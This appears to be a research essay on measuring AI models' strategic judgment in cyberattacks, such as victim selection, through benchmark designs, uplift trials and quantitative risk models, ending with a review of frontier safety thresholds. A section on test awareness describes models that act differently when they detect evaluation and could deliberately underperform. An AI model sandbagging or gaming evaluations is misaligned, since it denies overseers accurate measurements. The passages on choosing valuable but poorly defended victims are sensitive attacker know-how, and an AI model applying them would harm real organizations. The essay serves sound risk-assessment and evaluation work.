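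The people who know most about planning attacks work for intelligence services or criminal gangs, and neither group publishes its methods. Security professionals who break into companies with permission are easier to recruit, but their clients choose the targets.

A good test could also help attackers, because a large set of problems with scored answers can be used to train a model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models trained on 7,076 forecasting questions, with the models' scores as the reward. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) offers the same replayable forecasting environments for testing and training. Attackers could use thousands of scored problems about choosing victims in the same way.

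| Design | What goes in | What is scored | Main weakness | Tried on attack planning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional organizations | invented firms with hidden values | the value of the firms picked | the designer decides what is valuable | no, though the parts exist |
| Replayed campaigns | what the attackers knew at the time | predictions of what happened next | the model may remember the outcome | no, but common in forecasting |
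| Blind comparison | one scenario for both AI and experts | which plan graders prefer | graders disagree | no, but tried in business |
| Randomized trial | people planning with and without AI | the difference in their results | it needs many people and dates quickly | no, only on technical hacking |
| Misuse logs | records of attackers using AI | which decisions AI made, and what followed | outcomes are mostly unknown | partly |

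### Fictional organizations with hidden values

A tester could give the model public profiles of, for example, 100 invented firms. Each firm would also have hidden properties, such as how much it would pay and how soon it would notice an intruder. The model could spend part of a limited budget on learning more before picking its victims, and the tester would then add up what those victims were worth. If access expired or gained value over time, the model would also have to decide when to act.

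Much of what such a test would need already exists. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulator in which attackers and defenders start with a budget, spend part of it on every action and sometimes fail. *Crisis-Bench* (2026) tests a different kind of strategy on 80 invented company crises. An AI system handles each company's public relations for seven rounds and is scored by a simulated share price that starts at $100. With Mistral Large 3, the average final price ranged from about $37 to $66, depending on the industry. Those prices alone are weak evidence about the system's judgment, since even an excellent adviser might not have saved the companies.

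A test of target selection has the same problem, so it needs a simple rule for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model picks five of the 100 firms. The best five are worth 50 points in total, and the model's five are worth 31. This sounds good, at 62% of the maximum. But a rule that just picks the five largest firms gets 28 points. The model's skill beyond the rule is:

(31 − 28) / (50 − 28) = 3/22, or about 14%

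So most of the model's apparent skill is the rule, which an attacker could apply with a spreadsheet.

Even the 14% figure needs some care, because it is measured against a maximum of 50 points that nobody could reach without knowing the hidden values. If the best possible use of the available facts would bring 40 points, the model has gained three of the 12 points open to it, or 25%. The three points could also be luck. If the gap between the model and the rule had a standard deviation of eight points across populations, the tester would need about 56 populations to reliably detect an average gap of three.

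In forecasting, a simple rule can be hard to beat. ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark, gives forecasters the current market price for some of its questions, so they could simply copy it. Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters scored worse than that price and that, allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none clearly beat it.

The biggest weakness of this design is that the designer has to decide what makes a firm valuable. If the designer assumes that large firms pay more, the test rewards models that share the assumption, even though the Dutch police found no sign that revenue affected whether a victim paid. Basing the hidden values on police or insurance records would be better than guessing, but those records also have gaps.

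Wargames have the same difficulty. According to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), early German wargames in the 1820s settled each move with tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to their own judgment because the rules were too slow. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming expert, calls the referee "the dominant player" because whoever decides how moves turn out controls the world that everybody else sees. The designer of a test with fictional firms has the same role.

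The designer can also miss a good reason to choose a firm. For example, the designer might give a small payroll company a low value, but a model might pick it because it has access to 50 other firms. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which calls for testing hacking agents on strategic decisions, suggests continually correcting the ground truth. This would help, provided the tester also rescores every earlier model.

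Psychologists and engineers have already built similar worlds to study human attackers. In *Challenges and Solutions in Using Virtual Testbeds to Study Hacker Cognitive Constraints*, Guarino, Kelle and colleagues (2025) describe simulated networks for five studies, for which they avoided existing datasets that participants might recognize. In a related US intelligence research program, Kim et al. (2025) studied skilled professionals attacking simulated company networks and tested whether their psychological biases predicted their tactics. Such studies could provide a human score to compare with the model's, although the participants did not choose which networks to attack.

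### Past campaigns with the outcome withheld

A researcher could take a real campaign, give the model only what the attackers knew on a certain date, and ask it what would happen next, a method forecasting researchers call backtesting. The facts would come from leaked chats, court papers and incident reports.

The usual measure is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), squares it, and averages the result over all questions. Lower scores are better. In the Dutch police data, for example, 21% of victims paid. A forecaster who said 50% every time would score 0.25, while one who always said 21% would score about 0.17 without using any information about individual victims. A model would have to score below 0.17 to show any judgment about individual companies.

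*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The difference is often large. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, one trained model scored 0.165 (lower is better) on test questions where 28.5% of the events happened. Always answering 28.5% would have scored 0.204, so the model did about 19% better than that rule.

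AI is now good at ordinary forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI with people with exceptional forecasting records. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) describes a newer contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals' lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

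An attacker needs to know what would happen if they attacked a particular company. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Historical records can't answer most of these questions, because they show what happened to the companies a gang attacked but not what the others would have paid. A replay of past events can therefore test predictions used to choose a victim, but it can't show that the choice was the best one.

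Published incident reports cause a more immediate problem, because a model's training data may include the outcome, as it would for SolarWinds. *Forecast-Dojo* instructs models to ignore any memory of how an event turned out, but *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that such instructions fail because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. Changing the names in a report might not help much either, since AI can already identify many anonymous forum users from what they write.

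Even a faint memory of the outcome can make a model's forecasting score misleadingly good. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model memory as a pull on the forecast toward the truth. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a 20% chance, and the event happened. The error is 0.8, and the Brier score, which is the squared error, is 0.64. If memory pulls the forecast halfway to the truth, the forecast rises to 60%, the error falls to 0.4, and the score falls to 0.16, so three quarters of the penalty is gone. In general, a pull of a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes *w*(2 − *w*) of the penalty, so even a pull of 30% removes 51%.

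The distortion is largest for outcomes that surprised people and that the training data covered well. This describes most famous hacks.

Researchers often check whether a model has memorized answers by comparing its results on questions from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled after their cutoffs, which the models couldn't have memorized, and four still did significantly better on the older questions, because models have more knowledge about the period near their cutoff. Better methods look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff itself, or compare the model with another whose training data ended earlier. Both methods need many questions, and there may not be enough well-documented campaigns to supply them.

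The choice of test cases can also give away the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. A forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out a yes, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Similarly, we know about a hacking campaign only because somebody discovered it. A model that always predicts discovery would be right about every known campaign, but an attacker who relied on it would reject every plan, including any that would have gone undetected.

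Unpublished police or company files about recent attacks would avoid much of this contamination. But a tester would need permission to use them, and newer models might have learned about some of the cases from later news reports.

### Blind comparison with experts' plans

A tester could ask AI systems and experienced operators to plan an attack for the same fictional scenario, then have other experts rank the plans without knowing who wrote them. This design can cover questions with no single right answer, such as which supplier to compromise or how long to stay hidden.

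In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) tested AI models' strategic judgment on business decisions. They had 47 experts write 413 tasks based on real cases, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Two experts independently graded the answers of six AI models without knowing which model wrote each answer. An answer solved the task if it scored at least 3 out of 5 for quality and met at least 60% of the checklist. The best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9% of the tasks. On a subset of 33 tasks, answers by human experts solved 92.4%, and graders ranked them above every model's answer 74% of the time.

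The human lead is probably smaller than it looks. The experts who wrote these answers also wrote the tasks and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. They had rewritten their tasks, about 30 times on average, until a small AI model did badly on them, but nobody screened the tasks for being hard for humans.

The graders also often disagreed. The correlation between their rankings (Kendall's tau) was only 0.34 to 0.43, which means two graders would put the same pair of answers in the same order about 67% to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Experts might agree even less about attack plans, because most of the experience in that field is secret.

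Grading one task took each expert about five hours. Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 tasks would have been enough to separate the models, but grading that many would still take two experts about 1,000 hours in total. Few people with experience of government hacking could spare that much time, and many would need permission to take part.

Some wargame studies avoid grading decisions by measuring how often AI makes the same choices as people. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), experts and AI played out a US-China crisis and agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) also measures whether AI and people choose equally severe actions. These comparisons usefully describe how models behave, but a model that disagrees with an expert may have made the better choice.

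Experience from intelligence analysis suggests that experts' choices can be an unreliable answer key. In forecasting tournaments in the early 2010s, the best amateur forecasters reportedly did about 30% better than intelligence analysts with access to classified information. US intelligence agencies judge analysts' reports partly by their reasoning, including whether the reports explain uncertainty and consider alternatives. Graders of attack plans could do the same, which would give credit to a sound plan that fails through bad luck. But AI models write fluent explanations, so they might score well on reasoning even when their choices are poor.

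A written plan also doesn't show how its author would respond when something goes wrong. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) criticizes earlier tests for being limited to a single decision, which leaves out reputation and learning. A better comparison would have several rounds, in which the planner loses some access and a defender becomes suspicious, although this would take even more of the experts' time.

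AI judges would be much cheaper, but how they work can change the results. Epstein tested them on 378 actions from nine games, with every die roll held fixed. Judging the same actions again changed 3% to 6% of outcomes when the judges could adjust a difficulty taken from a rulebook, and 14% to 16% when they set the difficulty themselves. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight because most of the reversals cancelled out. Two tests could therefore give a model the same average score but rate different plans as good.

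Epstein measured whether rulings were consistent, not whether they were correct. Still, it would be sensible to start each grade from a written rule and have the judge explain any departure.

### Randomized trials of people planning with and without AI

A randomized trial directly measures uplift, meaning how much AI improves people's planning, while the other designs test the AI's own judgment. A researcher randomly divides volunteers into two groups, gives one group access to AI, and asks everyone to plan a campaign against fictional organizations. The researcher could score the plans using target values hidden from the volunteers, or use graders who don't know which group produced each plan.

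RAND has run such a trial for technical hacking and found that AI made no statistically significant difference. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people took part, half of them with AI. On the easiest of three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical backgrounds, but both figures are imprecise because the sample was small.

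A trial needs more people than one might expect. Suppose that 30% of people without AI produce a plan that meets some standard, and that AI raises this to 50%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). These choices bring the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 into the formula for the size of each group:

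n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5] / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

So the trial needs about 90 people per group, or 180 in total. If AI raised success only from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 350 per group. RAND had about 78 people in each half, which would give a 74% chance of detecting the larger rise if everyone attempted the same task. Analyzing only the novices would lower that chance.

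A finer score would reduce the number of people needed. In another invented example, if plans' scores had a standard deviation of ten points and AI raised the average by five, about 63 people per group would be enough. Having each person plan several campaigns would reduce the number further, as long as they didn't learn how the scoring worked.

A trial of planning might also overstate the uplift attackers would get, because the plans don't have to work in practice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies of whether AI helps people with dangerous science, including two in biology that suggest this risk. In one, AI made 57 novices working at a computer about four times as accurate. In the other, AI had no significant effect on the main outcome for 153 novices working in a laboratory. The tasks and the AI models also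 differed, so the setting may not explain the whole difference.

AI could make plans worse, for example by persuading a novice that an invented fact about a company is true. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence may not support. A trial should therefore check whether AI makes plans worse as well as whether it improves them.

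Trials also go out of date quickly. RAND collected its data between September 2025 and January 2026 and published the results in May. AI agents available in April could already solve every challenge on their own.

### Records of misuse

AI companies can see some of the decisions that attackers hand over to AI. A researcher could go through the companies' logs and record each strategic decision, who proposed it, whether the attacker followed the advice, and what happened afterwards. Unlike the other designs, this one studies real attackers pursuing their own goals.

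Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts is the closest attempt so far, although it didn't record who chose the victims. Its risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the possible harm, so an account can score fairly high even if it never attacked anyone. The score is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate, but Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so it can't show whether Claude's advice was good.

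Anthropic is developing ways to detect AI-directed decisions about where an attack should go next. If Anthropic also recorded how often attackers followed the model's advice, it could show how much they relied on that advice. The quality of the advice would still be hard to judge. For example, a researcher could check Claude's ransom ranking in the OALABS case only if the attacker demanded money from the companies Claude ranked and those companies disclosed what they paid.

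The logs also have no comparison group. An attacker who chose a profitable victim with Claude's help might have chosen the same one without it. Logs are therefore less useful for measuring judgment than for finding out which decisions attackers delegate and making the other tests more realistic.

### Models that recognize the test or refuse it

A model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began with "You are tested for alignment with human values."

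The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the models' answers. That factor was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian casualties for 12 models with it. In a test of target selection, a similar reaction could change which organizations a model ranks first, for example by moving every hospital to the bottom. An attacker who worded the request differently might get a very different ranking.

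Chupilkin's sentence is much blunter than the clues in a typical test, and the change doesn't show that the models were being deceptive. But *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testers should allow for AI systems that understand their situation and respond strategically. Such a system could do badly on purpose. Testers can vary the wording and compare the results, but a model that recognized every version as a test could still produce consistent results.

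Refusals are easier to notice but can distort the score just as much. Suppose the model in the scoring example refuses four times out of ten and averages 31 points on the other attempts. If each refusal counts as zero, its average is 18.6, well below the size rule's 28, and its refusals would look like a lack of skill.

In RAND's trial, half of the participants with AI were refused at least once, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. Refusals also lowered scores in *Crisis-Bench*, even though managing a company's public relations is legal. Testers should therefore report two scores, one from the public product and one from a version without safeguards, which AISI has used in its own tests. The second score is the relevant one for attackers who steal a model or use one that has no safeguards.

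### Keeping the test material secure

The experts' plans and their reasons for preferring one target to another are the most dangerous material, because they would be useful to a person as well as to a model. A tester could keep this material on isolated machines, use only fictional organizations, and never tell trial participants which plans scored best. A few dozen populations might be enough to measure a model but too few to train one well.

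Testers also have to reset the environment between runs. Sperisen and colleagues saw one AI model use progress that a different model had left behind, which saved time and money. In a test of judgment, leftover notes could reveal which firms were valuable.

If the test is secret, outsiders can't check whether it is any good. This is already a problem with Irregular's private scenarios, and it would be worse here because the score depends heavily on the designer's opinion of what makes a good target. A government institute could hold a sealed copy and ask experts who had no part in designing the test to review it.

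Testers could still publish the simple rule's score, the number of populations, the refusal rate and how often graders disagreed without helping an attacker much. Epstein also recommends reporting how many rulings each conclusion rests on. In the exercise he studied, one published finding depended on just 15 rulings, and most of the AI judges changed how often it appeared.

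## How would better strategic judgment change the expected harm?

Better strategic judgment could raise the harm from cyberattacks as much as better hacking would, because an attacker who picks victims well can do more damage with the same number of break-ins. Nobody has a good estimate of the size of this effect. The most detailed risk model of AI-enabled attacks bases its estimates on hacking tests, and its published example assumes that reconnaissance always succeeds, with or without AI.

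### Multiplying four factors

Expected harm is the average harm one would predict for a year. Risk models usually estimate it by multiplying four numbers:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

As an invented example, suppose 20 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $2 million of harm. That makes 10 successful attacks and $20 million of harm a year.

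| What changes | Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Harm per success | Harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 5% | $2 million | $20 million |
| Better hacking doubles the chance of success | 20 | 10 | 10% | $2 million | $40 million |
| Attackers give up on hopeless attempts sooner | 20 | 15 | 5% | $2 million | $30 million |
| Attackers choose victims that triple the harm | 20 | 10 | 5% | $6 million | $60 million |
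| Better hacking and better choice of victims | 20 | 10 | 10% | $6 million | $120 million |

Hacking tests mostly help estimate the chance of success, because the test designer picks the target and every flag counts the same. Strategic judgment can change the harm per success. It can also change the number of attempts, because attackers who waste less time on one company can move on to the next sooner.

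Some models leave out the effect of better target selection on the harm per attack. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) combines attackers and attempts into a single number of attacks. Its general formula allows AI to change any factor, but in its main calculations AI raises only the number of attacks and, for some types of attack, the chance of success. The main estimate would therefore stay the same if AI helped every gang find victims who had more to lose.

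### Valuable victims are often better defended

The $60 million row applies only if attackers can find victims who have three times as much to lose and are just as easy to break into, and often they can't. If the chance of success drops from 5% to 2%, the harm falls to $24 million. If these victims also take twice as long to attack, so that each attacker makes only five attempts, the harm is $12 million, which is less than before the attackers became choosier.

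The same dependence can distort the starting estimate. Suppose half of all companies are easy targets, with a 9% chance of success and $1 million of harm, and the other half are well defended, with a 1% chance and $3 million of harm. The averages are still 5% and $2 million, which suggests $100,000 of harm per attempt. The true figure is lower:

(9% × $1 million + 1% × $3 million) / 2 = $60,000

So 200 attempts spread evenly over both groups do $12 million of harm, but multiplying the averages gives $20 million. That method gives the right answer only if the chance of success and the harm are uncorrelated. It gives too high a figure when the companies with the most to lose are also the hardest to break into.

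In this example, an attempt on one of the most valuable companies does $30,000 of harm on average, compared with $90,000 for an easy target, so it would be a mistake for an attacker to choose targets by value alone. An attacker with good judgment would look for valuable companies that are badly defended. If an attempt has a 9% chance of success and $3 million is at stake, the expected harm is $270,000, or $54 million over 200 such attempts. The effect of better judgment therefore depends on how many of these companies exist and how well AI can recognize them from outside.

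### A detailed model of nine kinds of attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* quantifies all four factors. It models nine scenarios, each with a particular attacker, target and method. In the simplest, an amateur uses phishing to redirect a company's payments, and in the most advanced, a top state hacking unit steals missile and aircraft designs. The others cover data theft with bought passwords, a broker selling access, flooding a bank with traffic, ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large infrastructure such as power companies. The general method, which comes from the companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), is to estimate the risk without AI, ask experts how AI of a given ability would change each factor, and combine their answers by simulation.

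The researchers published one full example, about ransomware gangs of roughly ten people who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They estimate that, without AI, 10 such gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success causes about $0.8 million of harm, for a total of $102 million a year.

The 6.4% is the product of the chances of success at each step, because the gang has to succeed at all of them. It gets in 60% of the time, runs its malicious code 50% of the time, gains higher privileges 70% of the time, and so on up to encrypting the files. The researchers give reconnaissance a 100% chance of success because an attack can't begin without it, so a gang that fails at reconnaissance makes fewer attempts.

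Strategic decisions affect the number of attempts. The researchers list deciding whether a company is worth attacking as one of a gang's most time-consuming steps. They assume that half of attempts fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average attempt therefore takes 4.25 days. If a gang could recognize the five-day failures after one day, the average would fall to 3.25 days, and the same staff could make about 31% more attempts without getting better at hacking.

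### How hacking scores became estimates of harm

The researchers used two benchmarks to indicate AI's ability. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. For the small-company ransomware scenario, nine cybersecurity experts imagined attackers with an AI system that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty, and estimated each risk factor. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The experts then discussed their reasoning in a workshop and estimated everything again.

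This takes weeks or months of experts' time, so the researchers did it for only one scenario. For the other eight, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts.

The benchmarks are a poor guide to strategic judgment. Neither includes choosing a victim or negotiating a ransom, so the researchers estimated how AI would change ransom sizes using Cybench, which has many cryptography problems. They acknowledge that ransom size is "likely not heavily correlated with either benchmark." The human experts disagreed widely about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be good at getting victims to pay.

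The researchers also saved time by not asking about any step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time. That rule excluded both main information-gathering steps, reconnaissance and exploring the victim's network. They expect AI to improve reconnaissance, but they want the improvement to appear as a higher chance of success in later steps. This makes sense if better research helps a gang break in, but not if it leads the gang to a victim with more to lose, because that changes the harm per success.

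The scenario leaves little room for a better choice of victim, because the researchers fixed the victims' revenue in advance at $10 million to $50 million. The simulated experts thought AI might help a gang study its victims' finances, but expected little effect on ransoms because companies of that size can pay only so much. A gang with better judgment might choose a different kind of company.

### What the estimates show

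With the AI of October 2025, estimated harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most for the amateur's phishing. It fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts thought AI might hinder these attackers, but the fall is partly a statistical artifact, because their ranges were narrower than the original ones and left out some of the highest values. None of the four factors explained most of the increase across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the most important.

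Five mainly technical steps contributed most to the changes in the chance of success: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines, and doing the final damage. Reconnaissance was fixed at a 100% chance of success and couldn't improve, so this isn't evidence that AI helps less with it.

The table gives the most likely values for the small-company ransomware scenario. The figures with AI come from the simulated experts.

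| | No useful AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Reconnaissance succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gang gets in | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
| Victim's recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The strongest models of late 2026 are probably closer to the last column than to the middle one. In the last column, there are more gangs and attempts and it is easier to break in, but victims are no more likely to pay and ransoms are no larger. The most likely total roughly doubles between the two columns, from $103 million to $196 million a year.

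The uncertainty is much larger than that difference. With the AI of October 2025, the simulated experts' 90% range runs from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion, a factor of about 200. The human experts expected far larger increases for the same scenario, some more than ten times as large. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions, which seems right.

They also tried to find out whether AI would lead attackers to bigger victims. In the large-company ransomware scenario, the gang hopes for an average ransom of about $1 million instead of $100,000, but faces better defenses. They estimated that AI would hardly raise the number of gangs attacking large companies, but would raise the number attacking small ones. For infrastructure, in contrast, they estimated that more attackers would go after large targets. The researchers concede that "there is no simple equation for determining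 target uplift." Because they estimated each scenario separately, their model also can't represent a gang switching from small companies to large ones.

### A better choice for the attacker may not mean much more harm

A gang wants ransoms, but most of the harm in this scenario is the cost of recovery. The expected harm per successful attack is about $815,000, made up of $650,000 in recovery costs and $165,000 in ransom (30% of victims pay $550,000).

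Suppose AI helped the gang pick companies that are twice as likely to pay. The expected ransom would rise to $330,000 and the gang's income would double, but the harm would rise by only about 20%, to $980,000. It might rise by less, since some victims who pay recover faster.

Tripling the harm is therefore more plausible for a saboteur, who chooses victims to cause damage, than for a gang seeking money. A gang could still do much more harm unintentionally. If it learned that companies pay quickly when they can't survive a long shutdown, it would choose the victims for whom a shutdown is most expensive.

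### Bayesian networks

Simply multiplying factors together works poorly when one fact, such as the kind of company, affects several of them. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using Bayesian networks for this kind of problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects the probabilities of another. Given new evidence about one node, analysts can use the rules of probability to update the rest.

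The example of easy and well-defended companies makes a very small network. One node is the kind of company, and arrows lead from it to the chance of success and to the harm. Before an attack, there is a 50% chance that the victim is an easy target. If we learn that the attack succeeded, that chance rises to 90%:

(50% × 9%) / 5% = 90%

The average harm in successful attacks is therefore 90% × $1 million + 10% × $3 million, or $1.2 million. Multiplying this by the 5% chance of success gives the correct figure of $60,000 per attempt. But figures from past incidents, including the $1.2 million, reflect past attackers' judgment in choosing victims, so an analyst can't assume they will stay the same once AI changes how attackers choose.

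The ransomware model is a Bayesian network too, but its arrows run mainly from benchmark scores to the risk factors. Each scenario fixes the kind of victim.

Jackson and colleagues sketch a network for phishing, with nodes for the AI's command of language and the quality of the company's email filters. They treat better targeting as one of the main ways AI could help attackers, and suggest measuring it with capability tests and reports on what attackers are doing. But their example ends with whether an employee opens a malicious email. If an AI system picked more gullible employees, the result would change, but picking employees with more valuable access would make no difference without another node for what happens after the email is opened.

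Their network is an illustration and doesn't estimate the actual risk, though it makes it easier to see where numbers are missing. They found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities, a step that the ransomware researchers left to experts' judgment. They also warn that experts often disagree about these threats, that security companies may exaggerate them to sell products, and that someone has to keep revising the network's structure as attacks change.

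### Why incident data can't yet isolate AI's effect

Records of real attacks are too incomplete, and change too much for reasons unrelated to AI, to replace the experts' guesses. Jackson and colleagues say that "little to no information exists" on incidents involving AI. Even a complete list of those incidents wouldn't show what the same attackers would have achieved without AI.

Even the total harm from cybercrime is very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 10% increase due to AI would add $50 billion a year, but nobody could detect it within such a wide range. Reported losses are more precise but cover far less. The FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in 2024.

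Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The Anti-Phishing Working Group counted about 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, roughly four times as many as five years earlier. But that period began more than two years before ChatGPT came out, and the count doesn't separate out attacks that used AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites surveys by the security company Sophos in which the average ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year, and a later edition in which it fell by half, though the two may not use the same kind of average. With swings that large, a 20% increase in ransoms caused by AI would not be detectable in these surveys.

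Failed attacks are mostly invisible, which makes it hard to estimate the chance of success or the number of attempts. The ransomware researchers couldn't find figures for attempts, so they based one of their estimates on successes. They multiplied three or four successful attacks per person per year by ten people, then divided by an assumed success rate of about 10% to get 350 attempts per gang per year.

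However, some of the records behind that calculation count attacks per affiliate, and an affiliate can be a whole gang. If three or four is the figure for a gang, the same method gives only 35 attempts. The researchers' final estimate of 200 attempts, each with a 6.4% chance of success, implies about 13 successes a year, which is between the two readings. It is a sensible compromise, but a tenfold disagreement about how often gangs succeed would hide most effects that AI might have had.

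### What would narrow the estimates most?

The ransomware researchers found that the four factors contribute about equally to their uncertainty across the nine scenarios. In the small-company scenario with the AI of October 2025, the chance of success has the widest range, from 0.4% to 15%. Better records of failed attacks would help most there. Insurers and the companies that clean up after break-ins could collect these records, including how far each attack got and how much staff time the victim lost.

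But these calculations cover only the uncertainty that the researchers put into the model. Reconnaissance has a fixed 100% chance of success in the model, so it adds no uncertainty, even though nobody knows how much AI improves it. The most useful way to estimate the effect of strategic judgment would be to directly compare the victims people choose with and without AI, for example in a trial with fictional organizations.

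Such a comparison would have to record the chance of success and the time attackers spend on each victim, as well as the harm. In the invented example, suppose AI leads attackers to victims with three times as much to lose, but the chance of success falls from 5% to 2%. A test that measured only how much victims had to lose would overstate the increase in annual harm as $40 million instead of $4 million.

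A test of target selection would have to measure harm separately from the attacker's income. One model could be excellent at finding companies that will pay a ransom yet add little to the total harm, while another could find the one supplier whose failure would shut down hundreds of businesses. If both got the same score, the score would be almost useless for estimating risk.

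## Should official definitions of dangerous cyber capability include strategic judgment?

Official definitions should probably include strategic judgment, but it should not yet be a threshold that can delay a release by itself. OpenAI's definition already mentions attack strategies, but only for models that can also carry out the attack, and OpenAI hasn't published a separate finding on the ability to devise strategies. For now, it would be more useful to require developers to say which strategic decisions their tests left out.

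A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer or a rule requires extra safeguards. AI companies set their own thresholds in published safety frameworks. The wording matters beyond the companies. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

### What OpenAI's thresholds cover

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but it still applied these thresholds to GPT-6 Astra in September.

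A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. The second is that, when somebody gives it nothing more than a general goal, it can work out "novel strategies" for attacking well-protected targets and carry out the whole attack.

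The strategy condition could cover all four strategic decisions. If somebody told a model to disrupt a country's payments, the model would have to decide which bank or supplier to attack, what to learn about it, how to get in and when to act. But the model must also execute its plan against a well-protected target, so a model that was excellent at choosing victims but no better at hacking than an ordinary criminal wouldn't qualify.

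The word "novel" narrows the condition further. The framework's examples of novel operations use unknown flaws or new ways of controlling hacked machines. A gang's attack that used an old method on a better-chosen victim would not be novel in this sense.

OpenAI's High threshold may cover strategic judgment. A model reaches it by removing bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, "including by" automating whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. Read literally, these are only examples, so a model could also reach the threshold by assessing victims faster, if that is what limits a gang's attacks. OpenAI doesn't seem to test for this, since it previously assessed High capability with capture-the-flag challenges and a benchmark of known flaws.

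OpenAI's separate document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, serves as its safety framework under a California law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The highest of its three cyber capability tiers repeats the Critical conditions. The examples for every tier mention campaigns, from help with known methods at the lowest to "self-directed campaign orchestration" at the highest.

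The middle tier includes campaigns that are "long-running stealthy or short-running aggressive," which comes close to addressing when to act. But a model that can run both kinds of campaign may not be able to choose the one that suits a particular victim.

### Google, Anthropic and governments

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines cyber risk as models helping with the "development, preparation, and/or execution" of an attack. Preparation could easily include choosing and researching a victim, though the definition doesn't name either. Google DeepMind's published tests from 2025 measured some reconnaissance but did not score target selection.

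Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, relies heavily on risk reports. One chapter covers their contents, what the company may redact and how outsiders review them. Such a report could discuss strategic decisions without setting a pass mark for them. The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic issued version 3.0 in February, and the July version was the fifth of the year.

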